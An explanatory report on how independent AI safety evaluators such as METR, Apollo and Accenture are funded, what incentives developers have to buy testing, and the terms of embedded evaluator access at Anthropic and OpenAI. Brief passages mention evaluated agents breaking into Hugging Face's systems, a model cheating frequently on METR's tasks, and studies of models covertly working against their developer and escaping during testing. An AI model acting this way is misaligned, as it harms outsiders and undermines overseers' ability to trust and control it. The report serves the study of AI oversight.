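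METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which two employees and a contractor worked on. It does accept model access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. The tokens for a single evaluation might be worth tens of thousands of dollars at list prices. A year's tokens could be worth far more, because METR's engineers also use the models to write software.

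Under METR's policy, charities pay to examine the products of some of the fastest-growing companies in the world. The donors get a report that anyone can read. Their costs rise with each new model, and METR can plan a long study only if it expects them to keep giving. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still asking for money for all its main areas of work.

### How other evaluators earn their money

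Other evaluators combine grants, contracts and investment in different ways:

| Organisation | Legal form | Main sources of money | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Former non-profit, now a public benefit corporation | Grants, investment and paid work for developers | Software that monitors coding agents |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations and grants | Free tools for studying what models and agents do |
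| SecureBio | Non-profit | Mostly grants | Early detection of disease outbreaks |
| Irregular | For-profit | Developers and investors | Security research and defences for AI systems |
| Gray Swan | For-profit | Developers, governments and business customers | Red-teaming contests and protective software |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Investors and business or scientific customers | Tools for examining how models work inside |

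A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It can raise investment that a charity can't, although its investors will expect it to find customers. Apollo can sell its monitoring software to companies that use coding agents but have no interest in paying for a study of scheming.

Irregular sells the work closest to an ordinary security test. Under its former name, Pattern Labs, it tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could evade detection, attack simulated networks and exploit software flaws. In September 2025, it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for Irregular's findings because they can use them both to decide whether a model is dangerous and to protect their own systems.

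Gray Swan runs public contests in which people win prizes for making AI models misbehave. Developers and government bodies sponsor the contests, and Gray Swan sells businesses software that blocks similar attacks. Goodfire is further from this market. It studies the calculations inside a model, which could help an evaluator recognise deception that the model's answers don't show, but its customers also use these methods to improve models or learn about biology. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Nobody can tell from these investments how much Goodfire will spend on safety evaluation.

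Developers pay outsiders for some safety tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that it paid private consultants for some of the outside testing of o3, and that the payment did not depend on their findings. It did not say how much it paid. In October 2026, OpenAI said it was completing contracts with more outside safety assessors.

Developers pay more readily for evaluations that help them improve a product. LMArena (2026), a company that asks the public to compare models' answers, launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025. Its customers include developers and other businesses, and it counts OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. By its own account, sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million by December, over twice METR's contributions for 2024. LMArena then raised another $150 million from investors.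 The sales rate is based on a short period and may not last, but it shows that a private evaluator can find paying customers within months if its results show developers which answers users prefer.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest sums so far come from Anthropic and Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that staff from Faculty, an Accenture company, will work inside Anthropic to red-team its models, test safeguards and assess whether the models act as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area".

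Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it is doing so because the work is important and urgent, but that long-term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already proposed this in June, in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework. For now, Anthropic plans different arrangements for different evaluators. METR, for example, would fund its own participation.

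The partnership between Anthropic and Accenture isn't exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators and that Accenture will offer the same service to other developers. If Accenture trains several hundred people for this work, other developers could hire them too. Accenture would also gain a new line of business, which may be why it is willing to invest its own money.

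Anthropic and Accenture already do a great deal of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it would form a joint business group with Accenture and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is therefore paying an evaluator that is also one of its most important customers and sells services based on its models.

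It is hard to tell how much of the $2 billion will pay for evaluation. Anthropic describes the investment as capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture, in its press release, describes it as investment "in AI safety", which could include ordinary research or products for clients. It also isn't clear whether Anthropic's fees to Accenture count towards Anthropic's billion. Both companies say only that they "expect" to invest the money, and Accenture warns investors in the release that such statements are not guarantees.

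If each company spent $200 million a year on evaluation, their combined spending would be more than four times AISI's advertised budget. At METR's estimated cost per researcher, $200 million would pay for about 440 researchers, nearly nine times as many people as METR employs. That many experienced evaluators probably aren't available. Accenture would have to train people from other fields, pay consultants who know less about frontier models, or spend much of the money on computing and software.

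Accenture and Anthropic can easily afford the $200 million. It is about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue in its 2025 financial year, which was about $70 billion. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, and it has grown a great deal since. At the April rate, $200 million is less than 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, and METR's $71 million is less than one day's revenue.

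A better comparison would be with what developers spend on evaluating their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish that figure, and it would be hard to calculate because the same engineers may test a model's abilities for safety, marketing and further training. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the Accenture deal adds to Anthropic's safety work or partly replaces it.

### Money, staff or access

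METR seems to have more trouble finding staff than money. Barnes told Business Insider in 2026, before METR announced its $71 million, that the organization had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR had about 35 employees at the time. Her statement is more credible because a charity that depends on donations has little reason to play down its need for them.

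But the shortages of staff and money are connected. In her earlier post, Barnes called hiring METR's central constraint and said fundraising was also a constraint to some degree, because developers were offering rapidly rising pay. More money would let METR match more of those offers, but it would increase the total number of skilled evaluators more slowly, since many of the people METR could attract already work on AI safety elsewhere. Hiring a researcher from Apollo, for example, would give METR another evaluator without adding one to the field.

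Smaller organisations may struggle to fund themselves at all. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators needed a viable business model. METR is the best-known organisation in the field and raised its $71 million during a year of intense public concern about AI, so its success doesn't show that a new or narrower evaluator could do the same. Even METR's donors could lose interest when AI gets less news coverage.

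Money and staff are of little use to evaluators without access to the models. When METR's founders tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, they could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had access to the final version. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes this early work as informal and lacking the access a proper evaluation needs. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given an outside tester before releasing o3 was more than two weeks, with limits on how heavily testers could use the model.

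Access has improved since then. In early 2026, METR tested four developers' internal models. Anthropic later gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At the estimated rate, employing those six for a year would cost METR about $2.7 million, which it can now afford.

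Evaluators can do some work without a developer's help, as METR did in 2025 when it tested several released models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. But for unreleased models and a developer's internal agents, access is the hardest input to replace, because only the developer can grant it, while donors can pay for more researchers.

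## Would developers and their customers buy enough evaluation if left to themselves?

A developer that thinks only of its own money will pay for an evaluation if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Here *p* is the amount by which the test reduces the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss, and *s* is the share of the loss that the developer would bear. *C* is the cost of the test and *D* is the cost of any delay. Society gains from the test if the same inequality holds with *s* set to one, because somebody bears every part of the loss.

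Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A $20 million test has a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault responsible, and the developer has a 50 per cent chance of fixing what the test finds. The test then cuts the probability of the loss by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to society. A developer that would bear 5 per cent of the loss gains only $5 million, $15 million less than the test costs, so it doesn't buy the test and society misses a net gain of $80 million. The developer would have to bear at least 20 per cent of the loss to break even on the test.

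These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the true ones for a frontier model.

The gap between the two calculations depends on who would be harmed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop paying the developer, but outsiders, such as a company that a model hacks during its developer's tests, don't have that option. Trout works for AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and AIUC has an interest in selling insurance as the remedy, but the distinction is standard in the economics of accidents.

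### Methods and warnings that rivals use free

A developer that pays for a new sabotage test and publishes the method also helps its competitors, who can run the test on their own models. If the developer finds that a training technique leads models to hide their reasoning, competitors can avoid that technique too. Suppose three competitors reuse the $20 million test for $2 million each and cut their own risks by the same amount. Society now gains $400 million at a total cost of $26 million, while the developer that created the test still gains $5 million. That developer could keep the method secret, but then its competitors' models would be no safer.

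*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks. In its model, a benchmark's producer receives only a fraction of the benchmark's value to society, and stops spending when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. For example, suppose that spending *I* million dollars creates 20√*I* million dollars of value. Spending $100 million would be best for society, but a producer that receives half the value would spend only $25 million.

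The shortfall follows from Esposito and Zhang's assumption that producers can't capture the full value, but they don't measure how much producers do capture. They also argue that tasks become more expensive to replace as models improve, because useful tasks are harder to write and fewer experts can write them. A task that every model solves, or that none can solve, doesn't show which model is better. METR faces the same problem when it needs tasks that take a skilled person a month.

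Cooperation could reduce the shortfall. Trout gives the example of car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could share costs more easily than a large industry could. But they would have to agree on who pays while competing for the same customers.

### What a delay costs in a race

If the test postpones a launch by two weeks, the developer might lose $60 million in profit. Much of that money would go to rivals, because customers who can't buy the new model may buy a competitor's. If rivals gain $50 million, society as a whole loses only $10 million. Including the delay, the test costs the developer $80 million and society $30 million. Even a developer that would bear half the $1 trillion loss would refuse the test, because it would be worth only $50 million to that developer.

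Trout argues that the race affects safety work, citing press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI, about the same share chose one of those two answers, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this to mean that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The inference is weak because it rests on a small change in wording and on opinions about priorities, not on spending.

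A company short of money has another reason to hurry. If it is more likely to fail from slow sales than from a lawsuit, its managers will put sales first. Studies in other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms in financial distress. Trout applied this argument to AI start-ups in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. That revenue has since grown more than tenfold, so the argument probably applies less to Anthropic now, although a company with growing revenue can still lose money.

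Competition doesn't always reduce care. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted this. AI developers have also accepted some costs voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Still, adding a safeguard at launch usually costs a developer less than postponing the launch.

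### Rewards that come after managers have left

Developers pay for a test this year, but the accident it prevents might not have happened until many years later. Trout cites the sociologist John Downer, who argues that it is hard to hold managers responsible for preventing very rare accidents because they stay in their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter.

Suppose the $1 trillion loss is equally likely in each of the next 20 years, and an executive expects to stay for four. Only a fifth of the developer's $5 million gain, or $1 million, falls within her time there. She would have more reason to care about the other $4 million if she held shares for many years, or if investors rewarded careful testing immediately, which they can do only if they know about the tests and can judge them.

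The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic helped found their companies and may plan further ahead than a hired manager. Trout argues, however, that founders tend to be overconfident. People also often treat very small probabilities as zero. A manager who does this will see no value in a test that cuts a risk from 0.10 to 0.09 per cent, even if the test would benefit the company.

### Customers who cannot judge quality

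Customers could reward good testing by paying more for well-tested models, but only if they could recognise them. People who use a chatbot every day can see many of its mistakes and read reviews and benchmark results. Trout notes that business customers find it harder to judge the wider effects of a system they build into their work, because it is complex and changes quickly, and its training data is secret.

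Customers who can't tell developers apart may judge them all by the industry's reputation. A careful developer then shares the benefit of its care with careless ones. Suppose a $20 million test would raise trust in the industry enough to earn four equal developers $10 million each. None would pay for the test alone, even though the four together would earn $40 million from it.

Certificates, warranties and insurance can help customers compare products. Companies already offer these and customers want them, so Trout thinks it is harder to argue that the market fails seriously for small and medium-sized accidents that hurt customers. But better information wouldn't lead customers to buy enough evaluation to protect outsiders, because even a bank that understood every test result would pay only to reduce its own losses.

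### Why competition can raise spending on safety

Much safety work also makes a product better. A model that invents facts is unsafe and annoying, and a developer that solved the problem would win customers from its rivals. Competition can therefore increase testing for faults that customers notice.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models this process with one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the resulting fines and damage to their reputations. The provider bears neither directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

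The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, and decides how much safety training to add itself. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell, which determines their prices. Everyone tries to maximise profit. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the agency's own. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own data does. Even with a perfectly trained model, the agency would still face a cost of *a*. The parameter *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces them.

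An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain to the agency but not to the industry, so the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they acted as a single business. With five agencies, moderately similar services and *β* equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that they aim for about 50 per cent more safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

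More competitors don't always make chatbots safer, however. In a crowded market, each agency sells less, so it saves less by making its chatbot safer. Under the same assumptions, if five agencies competed instead of two, each would aim for about 17 per cent less safety data.

The provider may also spend too little. Suppose a $20 million investment in the model would save ten agencies $3 million each, but the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees. It would decline to invest because it would get back only $15 million, even though the industry as a whole would gain $10 million. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more, but each bargains separately.

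This is a good reason to expect a market for testing customer-service agents, since a company that wants a safer chatbot needs a way to check whether it has one. It is a much weaker reason to expect a market for long-range evaluation. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces. The competition is between companies that use the AI model, and the main version of the analysis has only one provider, so there is no race between developers. The main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers from accidents.

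### Would silence make buyers suspicious?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers may disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay each developer that stays silent according to the average score of all the silent developers.

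| Developers still silent | Average score that buyers assume | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | The developer with 10 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | The developer with 8 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4 | The developer with 6 |
| 4, 2 | 3 | The developer with 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Nobody needs to |

Buyers end up knowing every score. If frontier developers behaved like this, a safe developer would publish its test results, and customers would treat a rival's failure to publish as a bad sign.

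The result depends on developers losing little by disclosing. If proving a score takes away the equivalent of 3.5 points, the developer with 10 still discloses, because it keeps 6.5 points instead of the 6 it would get by staying silent. The developer with 8 would then keep only 4.5 by disclosing, less than the 5 it gets by staying silent, so disclosure stops after one developer. For frontier models, the loss could include delay and exposed trade secrets as well as the evaluator's fee.

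Voluntary disclosure also depends on sellers knowing the quality of their own products. A developer that never tested whether its model can sabotage research can honestly say that it has no results to publish. Buyers can't easily distinguish it from a developer that is hiding bad results, so avoiding the test may be safer for the developer than running it. Buyers must also care about the risk, and a bank has little reason to penalise a developer's silence about a danger to other people.

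In practice, disclosure is mixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and a lack of public information on subjects including safety practices and pre-release testing. Developers had already been competing for customers for years, so competition alone had not produced full disclosure. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let METR publish critical findings about their models, which suggests that a developer can see some advantage in openness.

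### What developers lose when something goes wrong

A developer can lose far more from an accident than it pays in compensation, because customers may leave and investors may expect lower profits for years. OpenAI's investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. If a $1 trillion accident would destroy a company worth that much, its owners would lose an amount equal to 30 per cent of the damage, and the $20 million test is worth $30 million to them. They should buy it if it causes no delay. They still wouldn't buy it with the two-week delay, which brings the total cost to $80 million.

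An accident can't cost the owners more than the company is worth, and this limit also weakens liability. If the possible loss were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the test would be worth $1 billion to society but still only $30 million to the owners.

One company's accident may also hurt its rivals. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American operators realised that one company's mistake could ruin them all, so they set up an institute that inspects plants and reports on their operators. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it followed a serious accident, and a federal regulator that could revoke licences backed it.

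The incidents of 2026, in which models under test reached outside companies, support both sides of the argument. Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI evaluation whose agents broke into its systems, yet it had to deal with the attack. In 2025, Trout had given a hypothetical example of a catastrophe that harms outsiders, in which a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. The Hugging Face incident shows that evaluation itself can harm outsiders. If the $20 million test carried a 0.002 per cent chance of causing the $1 trillion loss, society's net gain would fall from $80 million to $60 million, but a developer bearing 5 per cent of the loss would count only $1 million of that added risk. The developer would therefore have too little reason to pay for secure test environments.

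After the incidents, developers arranged more outside scrutiny, as one would expect if incidents threaten revenue. Anthropic made a deal with Accenture, and OpenAI planned contracts with more assessors. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports since 2025, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Developers may also have hoped to avoid stricter laws. And they can learn from incidents in time only if small ones come before a catastrophe.

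### Tests with two uses

A developer may buy a test for commercial reasons and also learn about catastrophic risks. Suppose the $20 million test also finds weaknesses in the developer's products, and fixing them is worth $18 million. With the $5 million the developer gains from avoiding the catastrophe, the total benefit is $23 million, which is more than the test costs, so the developer buys it.

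Cybersecurity tests are the clearest example of evaluations with commercial value, but tests for misbehaving agents are also commercially valuable. A company that uses an AI agent to write software doesn't want it to cheat on its tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, or to hide what it has done.

The overlap is smaller for other dangers. A bank learns almost nothing about its customer-service agent from a laboratory trial with novices. Even in cybersecurity, a developer has more reason to look for attacks on its own products than for attacks its models could make on a small hospital. Developers and their customers will therefore pay for some tests of catastrophic risk, but they will favour those that also help to sell or protect a product.

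### Testing in-house and free of charge

Developers may do a lot of testing themselves even if the market for outside evaluation is small. Their own staff already have access to the models and may do the work more cheaply. If they could run the $20 million test for $4 million, the $5 million gain would justify it.

In-house testing makes more tests worthwhile, but it doesn't change the share of the loss that the developer bears. A developer would still turn down a $10 million test worth $100 million to society. If the developer keeps the results to itself, rivals, governments and customers also learn nothing from them. A separate problem is that its staff or hired evaluators may not be free to report bad news.

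Donors can pay for tests because they care about the people who would be harmed. METR, which doesn't charge developers for evaluations, has $71 million in commitments, enough to cover three tests at $20 million each. But donations can't remove the cost of delay. A developer that gains $5 million from a free test will still refuse it if waiting for the results costs $60 million.

Donors also face a free-rider problem, since each can hope that another will pay. If developers come to rely on charity, they may spend less themselves. Donations are therefore most useful for funding methods and for studies that need little of a developer's time, and much less useful for getting a developer to postpone a launch.

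### Too little compared with what?

Gordon and Loeb, two economists who studied information security, showed in 2002 that under broad assumptions a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its own expected loss on protection, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to the controls that companies place on AI agents. Under this limit, a bank that expected to lose £2 million a year from its agent's mistakes should spend at most £740,000 a year on preventing them.

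The same rule sets different spending limits for a developer and for society. A 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion, so society could justify spending up to about $370 million on protection. A developer that bears 5 per cent of the loss has an expected loss of $50 million and a limit of about $18 million, which is less than the price of the test. But the rule was designed for ordinary security breaches, and companies can estimate those far better than a catastrophe that has never happened.

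Economists have also estimated how much a whole country should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies three numbers to get a rough answer:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that raising spending by 1 per cent would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.01 per cent of its current level. The 1 per cent in the calculation is that risk over the next two decades. The 180 is the value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million, divided by a year's consumption per person, about $56,000. Multiplying the three gives roughly 1.8 per cent of GDP a year.

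In Jones's fuller model, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP under the main assumptions and 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the average is above 8 per cent. These figures are based only on people alive today, and including future generations would raise them. But if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best level can be zero.

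*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that society would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove the risk altogether, even if the probability of doom were only 1 per cent, which is at the bottom of the range of expert estimates. This is the most that complete safety would be worth. Nobody offers complete safety, so the estimate doesn't show how much society should spend on measures that might fail.

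According to Stanford GSB (2026), 1 per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. METR's $71 million, AISI's advertised budget of nearly $90 million and an even yearly share of the $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture add up to about $560 million, less than 0.2 per cent of that $310 billion. This excludes smaller evaluators and the developers' own safety work.

Jones's estimates cover every way of reducing the risk, including research on safer models, so they don't give a target for evaluation. If evaluation deserved only 1 per cent of the $310 billion, that would be $3.1 billion a year, more than five times the $560 million. At METR's estimated cost per researcher, $3.1 billion would pay for about 6,800 people, well over a hundred times METR's staff.

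## Can an evaluator chosen, admitted or paid by the developer report freely?

More spending on evaluation would help only if evaluators could publish what they find, including findings that embarrass a developer. An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access to its models and staff, and future invitations. A rule that removes one kind of dependence may leave the others.

Money is the most visible way a developer can influence an evaluator. A firm that earns fees from a developer may lose them if it publishes unfavorable findings, and it may have other business with the developer to protect, as Accenture has with Anthropic. An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. The developer decides which version of a model the evaluator tests, for how long, and which employees it may question, so the evaluator can report honestly on everything it saw and still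 miss a serious fault.

Wanting future access from a developer can influence an evaluator even when it already has all the evidence it needs for its current report. Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

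Even a well-meaning evaluator may withhold findings to keep its access to a developer. Suppose it hopes to carry out five more assessments there, and thinks that publishing one embarrassing detail would add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing them all. On average, it would lose half an assessment by publishing. It might reasonably decide that half an assessment is worth more to the public than the detail. But an evaluator that reasons this way in every report will leave out a great deal over the years, and readers won't know what is missing.

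### Short tests and approved texts

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI released o3 the same month. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, with only simple software for running it as an agent, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance.

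METR charged nothing for this work and stated its limits. Readers therefore knew that the model could probably do more than the test showed, but not how much more.

Publicly funded evaluators also need access from the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify it.

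A developer can also control the text of an evaluator's report. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. METR still reported that the model cheated frequently, so OpenAI evidently approved a damaging result. Outsiders can't tell whether its staff asked METR to change anything.

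### What developers promised and evaluators demanded

Developers promised evaluators better terms after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, with "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

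On 18 September, evaluators and researchers set out their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people had signed by the time it was published, and the number later passed 200. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked for five things:

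- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers may redact secrets, but only for a limited time and for narrow reasons such as security and privacy.
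- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that would get more work if developers accepted these terms. Those organisations would also have to meet the terms, and some might fail. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would struggle to meet the ban on other significant business.

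On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The developers feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

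Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew could choose their methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Redacting a report and approving it can differ little in practice, because a fact about how a developer trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger.

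Six companies committed to independent evaluation in the White House Accord they signed on 29 September. The accord did not specify how evaluators should work, so each developer could still negotiate its own terms with each evaluator.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is creating three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.

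Only METR has reached the highest tier. Anthropic can't veto the findings of the six METR researchers who work there, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. The categories UA.News lists are customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

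SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterward, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review, when Anthropic can block its report.

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised. They meet most of the open letter's conditions on editorial control, but Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to admit and can decline to renew the arrangement.

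Anthropic compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the scheme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six people reading everything an AI developer's employees produce would have little time left for their own tests. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and banks can't remove them.

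### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each organisation has its own subject and terms:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; only staff OpenAI has approved |
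| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The scope is valuable in itself because it lets METR and Apollo do work that an outsider testing a finished model cannot. Within the training run it studies, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send questions to intermediate versions of a model and study training results together with the model's reasoning and the rewards it received.

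Apollo has also published its disclosure rules, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules for conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been down for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the failure. Without either, Apollo could publish OpenAI's refusal to confirm the claim and explain how the refusal limits the report, but it couldn't publish the claim.

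Critics mainly complain that these terms fall short of Altman's "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees are unlikely to take complaints about management to Apollo.

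Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams as well. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may be true, because the Accord sets no level of access, but the published terms don't provide the access Altman promised.

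Goodfire's position is the most ambiguous. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, since OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. If the report is accurate, Goodfire gave up a large sum to remain separate, but its owners know that the company they are assessing may make another offer.

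### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

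Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke the access afterwards.

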